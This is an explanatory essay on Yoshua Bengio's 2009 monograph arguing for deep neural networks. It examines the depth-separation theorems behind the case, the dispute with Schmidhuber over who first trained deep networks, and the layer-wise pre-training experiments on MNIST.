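# Yoshua Bengio's "Learning Deep Architectures for AI" (2009) and the case for depth

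## What Bengio argued in 2009

In November 2009 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, published *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, a 127-page monograph on machine learning. Machine-learning programs improve from examples instead of following rules written by people. Bengio argued that they would need many successive layers of processing, each building on the one before, to handle vision, language and other tasks associated with intelligence. Few researchers then worked on networks with many layers. In the monograph, Bengio argues for such networks and surveys methods that had recently made it possible to train them. He later shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, and the three looked back on the field in their Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2021).

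### Layers, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each unit, or artificial neuron, takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with an offset, and passes the sum through a curve that flattens at both ends. A layer is a row of such units, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. In Bengio's notation layer k computes

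hᵏ = tanh(bᵏ + Wᵏhᵏ⁻¹)

where h⁰ is the raw input (the pixels of an image, say), Wᵏ holds the layer's weights, bᵏ its offsets, and tanh is the flattening curve. Layers between the input and the output go by the name of hidden layers. The curve matters, because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

Training means finding weights that give good outputs. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and gradient descent repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute that direction efficiently for each weight. Supervised training of this kind needs labelled data, such as photographs that someone has tagged with what they show. Unlabelled data, such as the same photographs without tags, are much easier to get, and unsupervised methods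 search them for regularities without being given right answers.

### How Bengio counts depth

Bengio represents a computation as a graph with one node for each basic operation, and defines depth as the length of the longest path from an input to an output. If the basic operations are arithmetic and the sine, the function x·sin(a·x + b) has depth 4, because its longest path multiplies x by a, adds b, takes the sine, and multiplies by x. A kernel machine has depth 2 because it first compares a new input with stored training examples using a fixed similarity function, the kernel, and then takes a weighted sum of the similarities. A network with one hidden layer also has depth 2, counting the output layer. Decision trees, which sort inputs into regions by a series of questions, have depth 2 as well, and boosted trees, which combine the votes of many trees, have depth 3. Bengio calls learners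 with one to three levels shallow architectures. For comparison, he says the brain's visual cortex has 5 to 10 levels.

These numbers depend on which operations count as basic. If multiplication, addition and the flattening curve each count separately, a single neuron has depth 3, and the network with one hidden layer goes from depth 2 to 6. Bengio acknowledges this, noting that changing the set of operations can often be treated as multiplying the depth. He says what matters is whether an architecture has fewer levels than its task requires for an efficient solution. His wording is a little loose elsewhere, since he refers to levels of *non-linear* operations in his introduction, but one of the four steps in his worked example is an addition.

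Readers also need the idea of a distributed representation. A machine that has to store which of N integers it has seen can use N bits, one for each integer, and switch on only the matching bit (a "one-hot" code), or it can write the integer in binary, which takes log₂N bits. For N = 1,024, the one-hot code takes 1,024 bits and the binary code takes 10. The binary code is distributed because each bit helps describe many integers. Bengio's linguistic example is a word described by its possible parts of speech, its prefix or suffix, and whether it names a kind of animal. With n such yes-or-no features, a learner can distinguish up to 2ⁿ cases, though some combinations may never occur.

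### The chain of argument

Bengio starts from the explicit assumption that intelligent behaviour requires highly varying functions, which take a very large number of constant or linear pieces to approximate. His example is the label "man". Changes in position, orientation and lighting alter pixel values all over an image, so two pictures of men may differ greatly pixel by pixel. The pictures that fit the label form a convoluted region in the space of all images, possibly in several disconnected parts.

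Bengio argues that shallow architectures may need an enormous number of elements to represent functions of this sort. He draws on theorems showing that removing one level from a circuit can force an exponential increase in its size. His argument that size affects learning is his own, and it is less secure. Training has to set each element's parameters from examples, so he expects a compact solution to generalise better from a fixed number of examples, "short of other sources of knowledge" in the learning algorithm.

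Bengio made a separate argument against local estimators, which predict at a point mainly from nearby training examples. Kernel machines with the common Gaussian kernel are one example. He argued that these learners need examples for every rise and fall of the function, and that they cannot extend a pattern to regions without training examples.

Bengio's solution to both problems is a deep network with a distributed representation at each level. Depth reduces the number of elements needed because later levels can reuse what earlier ones have computed. In a deep circuit of sums and products, a product such as x₂x₃ may occur only once, but it would appear in a huge number of terms if the whole expression were expanded into a flat sum. In vision, detectors for edges and object parts could help recognise men and many other categories.

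The two complaints do not support depth equally. The argument about locality counts against Gaussian kernels and nearest-neighbour methods, but it does not show that ten layers are better than one. A network with a single hidden layer already has a distributed representation, and Bengio says that ensembles of decision trees have one too. To show that more layers are better, he needs the circuit theorems or experiments.

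When researchers trained deep networks by gradient descent from random starting weights, the results had generally got worse as they added layers beyond the first two or three. Bengio surveys a remedy called layer-wise pre-training, in which researchers set each layer's initial weights by unsupervised learning, from the input upwards, and then train the whole network on labelled examples. The main building blocks were deep belief networks (DBNs), which are probabilistic models with several hidden layers, and autoencoders, which are networks that learn to encode an input and reconstruct it from the code.

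He also gives six requirements for learning algorithms that are to approach AI:

1. They should learn functions with far more variations than there are training examples.
2. They should discover low-level, intermediate and high-level abstractions with little human input.
3. Their computing time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so that very large training sets are practical.
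4. They should learn from mostly unlabelled data.
5. They should exploit what many tasks have in common.
6. They should be strong unsupervised learners, capturing most of the statistical structure in the data.

Bengio treats depth as a means to meet some of his six requirements for a learning algorithm, not as a requirement itself. It mainly serves the first two, learning complex functions and learning abstractions with little human input, and to some extent the fifth, exploiting what many tasks have in common. Two of the six concern learning without labels. Bengio considers three other abilities equally important but outside his subject: handling context of varying length, making decisions that affect later observations and rewards, and actively gathering information.

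### An argument against the mainstream

Kernel methods, especially the support vector machine, were highly regarded at the time. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022) observes in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* that a history of AI written in the early 2000s would have given them more space, because they were behind many successful applications. Training one can also be a convex problem, in which case the procedure can't get stuck in an inferior local solution, as it can with a deep network.

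Interest in depth revived in 2006, when Hinton's group at the University of Toronto introduced DBNs and a way to train them one layer at a time. Bengio and LeCun (2007) presented much of the argument that Bengio later expanded in the monograph in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, a chapter in a book about kernel machines. They granted that a kernel machine can approximate any function, given enough data and computation. They focused on efficiency, which they measured in computation, training examples and the human labour of tailoring a method to a task.

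Bengio and LeCun pointed out that no learner can be good at everything, so every method has to favour some functions over others. The usual kernel machines favour smooth functions. Bengio and LeCun instead wanted to favour functions built up from simpler ones in several stages. They hoped this preference would suit the "AI-set", their name for all the tasks that an intelligent agent should be able to learn. They saw animal brains as proof that something could learn these tasks.

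The chapter is also advocacy. Bengio and LeCun adapted a scheme of Hinton's to sort research strategies into "defeatism" (designing the features by hand for each task), "denial" (trusting a generic kernel because it can approximate anything) and "optimism", their own strategy. "Denial" is a harsh label, since they accepted the mathematical premise of that view.

Bengio is more guarded in the monograph, at least about depth. He writes in the abstract that one "may need" deep architectures for AI-level tasks, which became "would need" in the publisher's blurb for the book. After presenting the circuit theorems, he says that they "do not prove" that the functions involved in AI tasks require depth, and he leaves open whether one, two or three levels are too few for such tasks. He also allows that no method will do much better than a local one if a function's many variations follow no underlying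 regularity. He expects AI tasks to have such regularities but offers no proof. The main practical obstacle was that gradient descent from random weights often failed in deep networks. The cause was still unknown, and Bengio lists it among 27 open questions near the end.

Bengio makes a stronger claim about unsupervised learning. He calls it "a crucial component" in building successful deep learners aimed at AI, and says at one point that its layer-wise form had been part of *all* the successful algorithms for deep architectures so far. A few pages later he discusses a counterexample, convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. These typically had five to seven layers, and LeCun's group had trained them with the error gradient to state-of-the-art results. Bengio suggests that their sparse connections might help the gradient pass through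 the layers, which he calls an untested idea, or that their structure might happen to suit vision.

### Who first trained a deep network

Bengio writes in his introduction that researchers had wanted to train deep networks for decades, but "no successful attempts were reported before 2006". He exempts convolutional networks in a footnote. Later he says only that deep networks were "generally" too difficult to train. Bengio, Lamblin, Popovici and Larochelle had made an even weaker claim in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2007), writing that until recently "it was not clear how to train" deep networks.

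The unqualified claim is wrong if Schmidhuber's history is right. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a learning method for networks with any number of layers. Schmidhuber told Serious Science that the units in these networks computed polynomials. The method fitted one layer by regression, used its outputs as inputs to the next, and pruned unneeded units using separate validation data. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. Schmidhuber's other main example is his own 1991 system, a stack of recurrent networks, whose activity at one time step feeds back into them at the next. Each network learned to predict its next input and passed only the inputs it failed to predict to the network above. By 1993, he reports, the system had solved tasks that required more than 1,000 successive computational stages.

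Both cases count as deep by Bengio's own definition. Eight layers of non-linear units are well beyond three levels, and he describes a recurrent network, unfolded over a long sequence, as "a very deep architecture". Schmidhuber has an apparent conflict of interest, which he acknowledges, and his evidence for the eight-layer network is the method's long use rather than a measured gain over shallower networks. But Bengio wrote that there had been no success at all, and the two cases show that he was wrong.

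The narrower claim that ordinary, fully connected networks with many layers had mostly done badly under gradient descent from random weights holds up. Schmidhuber agrees that before the 1990s gradient-based training worked well only for shallow networks. His 1991 system also supports Bengio's case for unsupervised pre-training, since it relied on the same method. The long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that he and Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997, fits Bengio's argument less well because it learned across very many time steps under supervised training.

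Schmidhuber's best-known protest was against a later paper, a review article in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015), he attacked it for leaving out Ivakhnenko, whom he calls the father of deep learning, and he later extended the complaint to their Turing Award in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*. According to a 2015 Chinese blog report, *深度学习大神也撕逼?*, LeCun thought a point-by-point rebuttal futile and replied in general terms that people who had ideas such as the chain rule early on had not made them work in learning machines. Analytics India Magazine quotes him making a similar point, that the hard part is often "to instantiate those ideas into things that work". Synced (2020) reported that Hinton, answering a related complaint about backpropagation, conceded that he had missed earlier inventors and claimed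 credit for showing clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations. LeCun's defence may be fair where the earlier work was only an idea, but it is a weak answer in the case of Ivakhnenko and Lapa, whose method ran, learned, and was still in use in the 2000s.

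## What theorems say about depth and local learning

Bengio used theorems about circuits to argue for many layers, and theorems about how many examples local estimators need to argue against those estimators. Both arguments use parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. Working through small cases by hand is easy and shows fairly quickly where the theorems apply to neural networks and where they don't.

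### Parity on ten bits

A logic circuit with two levels, a row of AND gates feeding a single OR gate, can compute any yes-or-no function of its input bits. Each AND gate outputs yes for some of the possible inputs, and the OR gate outputs yes if any AND gate does. The worst case for this design is parity, the function that outputs yes when the number of 1s is even. Flipping any one bit changes the right answer, so with ten input bits, an AND gate that ignored one of them would accept odd strings as well as even ones. Every AND gate therefore has to use all ten bits, which means it accepts only one string. Of the 1,024 possible strings, 512 have an even number of 1s, so the circuit needs 512 AND gates. Each extra bit doubles that number.

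A deeper circuit is far smaller. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Nine XOR gates in a tree four levels high reduce ten bits to a single bit, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. Negating that bit gives the answer, which is 1 if the number of 1s is even. Each XOR can be built from two ANDs, an OR and some negations, so the circuit uses 27 AND and OR gates in total.

Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that adding a third or fourth level does not remove the difficulty. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (2026) gives his bound as follows. For any fixed number of levels d, a circuit that computes n-bit parity must have size at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))), where c is a constant. Each added level greatly reduces the required size, but the size stays manageable only if the number of levels grows with n.

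This bound does not apply to neural networks, because their units can sum their inputs. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. Suppose a hidden layer has ten such units, each receiving all ten bits with weight 1, and their thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. If the string contains s ones, exactly the first s units switch on. An output unit then adds up their outputs with alternating weights of +1 and −1, which gives 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. One hidden layer of ten units is enough, so parity does not show that neural networks need more than one.

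A second hidden layer reduces the number of connections needed to compute parity. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks with moderate-sized weights and sigmoid units, which are smooth versions of threshold units. Computing the parity of n bits takes about n² connections with one hidden layer, up to logarithmic factors, and a number proportional to n with two. This gain from depth is much smaller than the exponential gap for logic gates.

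### The theorems Bengio used

Bengio begins with the fact that most functions of n bits need exponentially many gates in a two-level circuit. The same is true for circuits with any number of levels, because there are far more functions than small circuits, so this fact is not an argument for depth.

Håstad's work supplies the better argument. For every k, there are functions that a small AND/OR circuit with k levels can compute, but that need an exponentially large one with k − 1 levels. Theorists call this a depth separation. In 1991, Håstad and Mikael Goldmann extended it to circuits of threshold units with positive weights. Bengio singles out this theorem because threshold units are a simple kind of artificial neuron.

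Their functions are trees of alternating AND and OR gates. Each gate takes N inputs at the top and bottom levels and N² in between, so a tree with k levels has N^(2k−2) input bits. With k = 3 and N = 10, the tree has 10,000 input bits and 1,011 gates. Any positive-weight threshold circuit that computes the same function with one level fewer needs at least 2^(cN) units, for some constant c > 0 and all sufficiently large N. For k = 3, N is the fourth root of the number of inputs, but this bound still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs.

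Allowing only positive weights is a severe restriction, because switching an input from 0 to 1 can then never switch the output off. Such a circuit cannot compute parity at any size or depth. The ten-unit network above depends on its negative output weights. Ordinary training produces weights of both signs, and the theorem leaves open whether negative weights would let a shallower network compute the AND/OR trees with few units.

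With both positive and negative weights allowed, a variant of parity restores an exponential gap, though only at the lowest depths. The function takes two strings of n bits and tests whether the number of positions where both have a 1 is even. Two hidden layers can compute it with 2n threshold units, n to find the matching positions and n to count them. András Hajnal and colleagues proved that one hidden layer needs exponentially many units if the weights stay moderate. According to Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, no known depth separation on binary inputs goes beyond depth 2 (one hidden layer) versus depth 3 (two), either for threshold units or for the rectified linear units common today. At depth 3, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* proves that one explicit function needs about n^1.5 sigmoid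 units with moderate weights, which is far from exponential. Bengio counted architectures with up to three levels as shallow, so he most needed a theorem separating three levels from four for ordinary weights, and no such theorem is known.

### Why local learners need so many examples

Bengio's second argument is about examples. A Gaussian kernel machine predicts

f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / σ²)

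where the xᵢ are stored training examples, the αᵢ are learned weights and σ sets how far each example's influence reaches. The exponential is a product of one factor per input coordinate, and a large mismatch in any coordinate makes the whole product small. Bengio therefore describes the kernel as a soft AND, and each stored example does resemble one of the 512 AND gates in the parity circuit.

Bengio cites proofs that the number of examples a Gaussian kernel machine needs grows in proportion to the number of times the target function rises and falls along a straight line through the input space. For parity, the number needed to reach a given error rate is exponential in the number of bits. With ten bits, each string has ten nearest neighbours, one for each bit that can flip, and all ten have the opposite parity, so a learner that predicts from those neighbours is wrong every time.

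A local learner may do well on a function of a thousand variables if the function changes slowly, so, as Bengio points out, high dimension alone does not cause this problem. His example of a hard case is a handwritten 4 that is rotated and shrunk. The resulting images form a curved surface in the space of images, which a local method covers with flat patches. If the surface bends sharply, the number of patches it needs may grow exponentially with the number of ways the digit can vary.

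The theorem is about a particular kernel, though. Parity is periodic in the number of 1s, so a learner given the feature cos(π × number of 1s) could fit it with a single weight. Bengio grants the general point, using periodic functions as his example. The proofs are an argument against assuming only that the target function is smooth.

Decision trees have a similar weakness. A tree fits a separate answer in each of its regions, so it too needs at least one example per variation. For ten-bit parity, it needs 1,024 leaves. Ensembles ease the problem because the regions of different trees overlap. In Bengio's illustration, three trees that each cut a plane in two together divide it into seven regions, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

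Combining decision trees does not overcome their difficulty with parity. Suppose each tree tests at most nine bits of any ten-bit string. Every leaf then leaves at least one bit untested, so exactly half the strings that reach it have an even number of ones. Each tree's output is therefore uncorrelated with parity, and so is any weighted sum of such outputs. As a result, no weighted vote of these trees, however many there are, can give the correct parity for every string.

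### Other units and real-valued inputs

Bengio left open whether the limits on logic circuits carry over to other kinds of unit. For rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, part of the answer came from Matus Telgarsky in 2016. His building block is the tent map, which Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021), in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, write as

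t(z) = max(0, 2z) − max(0, 4z − 2)

The tent map rises in a straight line from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at z = 1. Two rectified linear units can compute it on this interval. Each time the map is applied to its own output, the number of straight pieces doubles, so ten applications give a zigzag with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. A network with ten hidden layers of two units each, 20 in all, computes this zigzag exactly. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can add only one bend to a function of one variable. The zigzag has 1,023 bends, so such a network needs at least 1,023 units to compute it exactly.

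Most of that reduction in units comes from the second hidden layer. Five applications give a zigzag with 32 pieces, which one layer of 32 units can produce. Feeding that zigzag into a second copy of the layer gives all 1,024 pieces with 64 units in total. Further layers help more as the zigzag gets longer. Telgarsky proved that for every k, a narrow network with about k³ layers can compute some zigzag that networks with about k layers cannot even approximate without around 2ᵏ units.

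So the answer to Bengio's question is yes for some functions, but they are strange ones. In the ten-fold zigzag, moving the input by a thousandth can change the output from 0 to 1, and few practical tasks are that sensitive.

Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, also in 2016, separated depth 3 from depth 2 with functions of many variables that depend only on the distance from the origin. Safran, Eldan and Shamir explain the intuition in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019). A network with two hidden layers can first compute the squared distance by summing the squared coordinates, then apply a function of that one number. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's output varies in only one direction, and approximating a function that varies in all directions takes exponentially many units. The 2016 proof puts no limit on the weights, but its target function jumps up and down across many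 thin shells, whose number grows as the square of the dimension.

Safran, Eldan and Shamir showed that the jumping matters. They proved that one hidden layer of polynomial width is enough if a function of distance changes gently and the required accuracy is fixed. The network their bound allows can still be enormous, since the exponent of the polynomial grows as 1/ε⁹ for an error of ε, which is a billion times some constant at ε = 0.1. But the bound rules out an exponential gap for the kind of function that had seemed the natural example.

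Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) recovered the gap by embedding the matching-positions problem above, which is defined on bits, in a gently varying function on a ball of radius 1. A polynomial-size network with two hidden layers can approximate this function as closely as desired. With one hidden layer, the error stays above a fixed constant unless the width or the weights are exponential in the dimension. Rapid oscillation therefore no longer explains the gap, but the example is still artificial because most of the probability in the input distribution lies close to exponentially many separate points.

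Similar results are hard to prove at greater depths. Vardi and colleagues call a function "benign" if its rate of change is at most polynomial in the number of inputs and a computer can evaluate it in at most exponential time. They showed that a network can turn real inputs into bits, simulate a threshold circuit and turn the result back into a number, using two extra layers. Proving that polynomial-size networks of depth 4 cannot approximate some benign function would therefore also prove a lower bound for threshold circuits of depth 2 that complexity theorists have sought for decades. From depth 6, a further obstacle is that the usual style of proof would break pseudorandom functions that most cryptographers believe are secure. Telgarsky's zigzags avoid these obstacles only because they change exponentially fast and so are not benign.

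Krishnan and Mossel avoided this obstacle in another way. Their function takes n input bits, which select a set of primes, and outputs the product of the primes' square roots. A network of depth n + 1 and constant width computes the product exactly, and much shallower networks of polynomial width cannot. The gap depends on infinite precision, since a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the product's first n binary digits.

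The obstacle is a limit on what anyone can prove, so the lack of a theorem is not evidence that extra layers are useless. The obstacle may also be temporary. Krishnan and Mossel described separations for threshold circuits as still open in mid-2026, but AI systems have since settled related questions. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) describes absorbing the news that OpenAI and Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November.

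### From representing to learning

None of these theorems on depth involves training. Bengio's step from compact representation to better generalisation relies on a standard result. A learner that picks from all the networks it can describe in B bits needs a number of examples roughly proportional to B, so compact networks need fewer. But the result assumes that the learner finds a network that fits the examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats representation, optimisation and generalisation as separate problems, and Bengio's step goes from representation to generalisation without addressing optimisation.

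The parity problem shows that a network can be large enough to represent a solution and still get no usable information from the gradient about how to find it. In this problem, the right answer is the parity of an unknown subset of 100 bits. Slightly more than 100 random examples usually identify the subset, because each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknown bits. Gradient descent does badly on the same problem. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs and are therefore uncorrelated, so the average gradient is almost the same for nearly every possible target. The part that depends on the target shrinks exponentially with the number of bits and becomes too small to detect through sampling noise.

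Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, found the same problem with functions chosen to favour depth. They used fractals such as the Cantor set, which is what remains of an interval after repeatedly removing the middle third of every piece. The network has to distinguish points in the set from points in the gaps. A deep network can do this with few units by folding copies of the pattern onto one another, much as the tent map does, while a shallow one needs exponentially many.

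Whether training succeeds depends on where the negative examples lie. If they all lie in the smallest gaps, a randomly initialised network is almost certainly linear across each tiny interval, so the contributions of positive and negative examples to the gradient average to zero. The network then stays at 50% error, the same as guessing. The guarantee holds only in extreme cases. For a network of depth 5 and width 100, guaranteeing this failure with 90% probability takes about 36 rounds of removal, which leaves intervals about 10⁻¹⁷ long.

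Training ran into trouble much earlier in Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's experiments, which used 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor pattern with five levels. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, deeper networks did better with fewer parameters, and a wide enough network of depth 5 had almost no error. As more of the negative examples were placed in the finest gaps, accuracy fell sharply. Wide networks learned a Sierpinski triangle with either distribution of examples, however. Even when training succeeded, the networks needed many more parameters than the most compact solution, so training did not find the compact network that Bengio's argument relies on.

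Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that, in general, gradient training of a deep network will fail on any task where shallow networks can do no better than chance. If so, gradient training cannot learn the functions that show the most extreme depth separations, and depth can help only where a shallow network already gets part of the answer.

In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee proved in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* that a network whose depth grows as the logarithm of the number of inputs, d, can efficiently learn certain functions that networks of constant depth and polynomial width cannot approximate well. Inputs are +1 or −1, so a product of inputs is a parity. In the simplest case, the target is a sum of products of pairs, fours, eights and so on, up to the product of all the inputs. Training first finds the useful pairs, then multiplies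 them to get candidate products of four, keeps those that match the target, and repeats the process for larger products.

Learning the small products helps a network learn the larger ones, whereas a lone parity has no such intermediate steps. With 1,024 inputs there are ten sizes of product, each accounting for a tenth of the target's variance, so a shallow network can get some of the function right. This partial success fits the conjecture of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz.

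The assumptions are strong. Inputs are uniformly random, and the learner multiplies features directly. It trains one layer at a time, adjusting one weight after another on fresh examples, whereas ordinary training adjusts all the layers together. The lower bound covers smooth units such as tanh and requires tightly bounded weights. With two hidden layers, the norm of each weight matrix may grow no faster than the 4,096th root of d.

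The result depends heavily on that last condition. Since the target is a sum of parities, the counting trick from the ten-bit example applies to each of them, and a single hidden layer of about d·log₂d threshold units would represent the whole function. Very steep smooth units would come close, but only with weights far beyond the limit. Ren and colleagues have shown that depth can help a network learn functions as well as represent them, for a training procedure and a family of functions designed to suit each other. They suggest studying ordinary end-to-end gradient training in future work.

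## Experiments on training deep networks layer by layer

The theorems don't establish whether gradient descent can find good weights for a deep network, so Bengio had to rely on experiments for that part of his case. With layer-wise pre-training, the whole network has reasonable weights before any error signal has to travel back through many layers.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a probabilistic model with two layers of units, each of which is either 0 or 1. The visible units hold the data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, and the hidden units learn to represent features of it. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but no two units in the same layer connect. Bengio defines the energy of a visible pattern x together with a hidden pattern h as

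E(x, h) = −b·x − c·h − h·Wx

where W holds the weights, and b and c are the offsets of the visible and hidden units. The probability of each pair of patterns is proportional to e^(−E), so pairs with low energy are likely. Given x, the hidden units are independent of one another, and hidden unit i switches on with probability

P(hᵢ = 1 | x) = σ(cᵢ + Wᵢx), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the usual formula for a sigmoid neuron. It also works in the other direction, giving the visible units' probabilities from the hidden units.

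Training should make the observed data more probable. The exact gradient is a difference between two averages, one taken with training examples on the visible units and the other over patterns that the model generates. Getting the second average right takes a long sampling run, in which the two layers update in turn many times. Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts the run at a training example and stops it early. The shortest version, CD-1, has four steps:

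1. Compute the hidden units' probabilities for a training example x, and sample a hidden pattern h from them.
2. Sample a reconstruction x′ of the visible units from h.
3. Compute the hidden probabilities p′ for x′.
4. Add ε(hxᵀ − p′x′ᵀ) to the weights, ε(x − x′) to the visible offsets and ε(h − p′) to the hidden offsets, where ε is the learning rate.

If an RBM has two visible units, one hidden unit, weights (1, −1) and zero offsets, the input (1, 0) makes the hidden unit fire with probability σ(1) = 0.73. If it fires, the visible units switch on with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. If both switch on, the reconstruction is (1, 1), for which the hidden unit fires with probability σ(1 − 1) = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights then change by 0.1 × [(1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1)] = (0.05, −0.05) and become (1.05, −1.05). The visible offsets become (0, −0.1) and the hidden offset becomes 0.05.

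There are only four possible visible patterns, so their exact probabilities are easy to compute. This update raises the probability of the training input (1, 0) from 41% to 44% and lowers that of the mistaken reconstruction (1, 1) from 22% to 20%. A single sampling step gives a biased estimate of the gradient, but Bengio cites experiments in which most of the estimate's components had the right sign.

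### Stacking the layers

To build a DBN, researchers train an RBM on the data, fix its weights, and use the activity of its hidden units as training data for a second RBM. They can repeat this for as many layers as they want. For classification, they copy the weights into an ordinary network, add an output layer, and adjust all the weights by backpropagation on labelled examples, a stage called fine-tuning.

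Hinton's group had a partial guarantee for stacking RBMs. If the second RBM starts with the transpose of the first one's weights, training it cannot make the data less probable than under the first RBM alone. Bengio notes that researchers usually did not meet this condition in practice, because their layers had different sizes and other starting weights. The guarantee also covers only how well the model fits the images, not how well it classifies them.

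Autoencoders can replace the RBMs, each taking the previous one's code as its input. An autoencoder with at least as many code units as inputs could just copy its input and learn nothing useful. Such autoencoders learned useful codes anyway, which Bengio attributes to training procedures that keep the weights small.

The denoising autoencoder deals with the copying problem directly. It receives an example with a random selection of the values, as many as half, set to zero, and is trained to restore the original. To do this, it must predict the missing values from the others, which requires learning how the values depend on one another. DBNs typically did better than stacks of ordinary autoencoders, but Bengio reports that they had no such advantage over stacks of denoising autoencoders.

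### Pre-training and depth on handwritten digits

Most of the evidence came from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them reserved for testing. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* compared networks that had three hidden layers, usually of 500 to 1,000 units each, to a network that had one hidden layer. In a second experiment, the last hidden layer had only 20 units.

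| Network | Test error | Training error, 20 units in last hidden layer | Test error, 20 units in last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, pre-trained as RBMs | 1.2% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Three hidden layers, pre-trained as autoencoders | 1.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Three hidden layers, pre-trained one at a time with labels | 2.0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Three hidden layers, no pre-training | 2.4% | 0.59% | 2.2% |
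| One hidden layer, no pre-training | 1.9% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

Without pre-training, the deep network did worse than the shallow one, but with pre-training it did clearly better. The shallow network was not pre-trained, however, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from depth.

In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, with and without unsupervised pre-training, using up to 400 random initializations for each design. Without pre-training, errors rose after the second hidden layer, results varied more between initializations, and networks with five hidden layers failed to train. With pre-training, errors fell steadily up to four hidden layers and rose at five.

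On this task, at least, most of the gain at low depths came from pre-training rather than from added depth. With one hidden layer, the average error was 1.81% without pre-training and 1.41% with it. Adding a second pre-trained layer lowered the error only to 1.37%, a drop smaller than the variation between random starts.

Bengio also reports results for the deep Boltzmann machine, a relative of the DBN in which each middle layer receives input from the layers above and below. Its error rate on MNIST was 0.95%, compared with 1.2% for the DBN, a difference of 25 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Starting from weights learned by RBMs was crucial to this result.

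Pre-training can help only if the structure of the inputs is related to the labels. Images of different digits form fairly distinct clusters, so MNIST is a favourable case. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* also tried to predict the next month's return on cotton futures from past returns. A standard DBN had a test error of 45.0%, against 43.0% for a deep network without pre-training. Switching to visible units suited to continuous data reduced the DBN's error to 35.8%, and also using the labels during pre-training lowered it further, to 31.4%.

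### Optimisation or regularisation

Researchers disagreed about why pre-training helped. It might help optimisation by letting gradient descent reach a lower training error, or it might act as a regulariser, a restriction that makes a network fit its training data less closely but predict new cases better.

In the 2007 experiments, the benefit of pre-training initially looked like regularisation, because even the networks without pre-training made almost no training errors. Bengio and his co-authors suspected that the last hidden layer was large enough to memorise the examples, hiding poor training in the lower layers, so they cut it to 20 units. The deep network without pre-training then made more training errors than the pre-trained ones, which supported the view that pre-training helps optimisation.

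Erhan and colleagues repeated the test and got the opposite result. Training in the original test had ended when validation results stopped improving, and this early stopping is itself a form of regularisation. When training continued, the pre-trained networks ended with a higher training error and a lower test error.

Other results supported the same conclusion. Manzagol, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *The Difficulty of Training Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-Training*, had found that pre-trained networks did better on new images than other networks with the same training error. Erhan and colleagues confirmed this over 400 random starts. They also varied the layer size from 25 to 800 units and found that pre-training helped large networks but hurt small ones. Better optimisation alone would not explain the harm. Erhan and colleagues suggest that a small layer can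 represent only the main ways images vary, which may not be the ones that distinguish the digits.

Bengio describes a test of whether pre-training acts like an ordinary regulariser, whose benefit should shrink as the data grow. The test used a practically endless supply of distorted digits. One network with three hidden layers was trained on 10 million labelled images. Another used the first 2.5 million images for unsupervised pre-training and was given labels only for the other 7.5 million. The second network ended with a lower error, despite having a quarter fewer labels.

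Erhan and colleagues also found that the benefit persisted, and that a pre-trained network with one hidden layer made fewer errors on the 10 million training images themselves. This suggests that pre-training helps optimisation. The evidence is weaker than for ordinary MNIST, though, because they used only one random start for these runs.

They tried to reconcile the findings by looking at how training unfolds, and on their account much of the dispute was about what to call the effect of pre-training. Weights tend to grow during training, which makes the network more non-linear and the region it is in harder for gradient descent to leave. Early examples therefore have a lasting influence, and pre-training places the network in a region that fine-tuning does not leave. Pre-training thus restricts the final solution, as a regulariser does, but more data do not remove the restriction.

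### Better starting weights and rectified units

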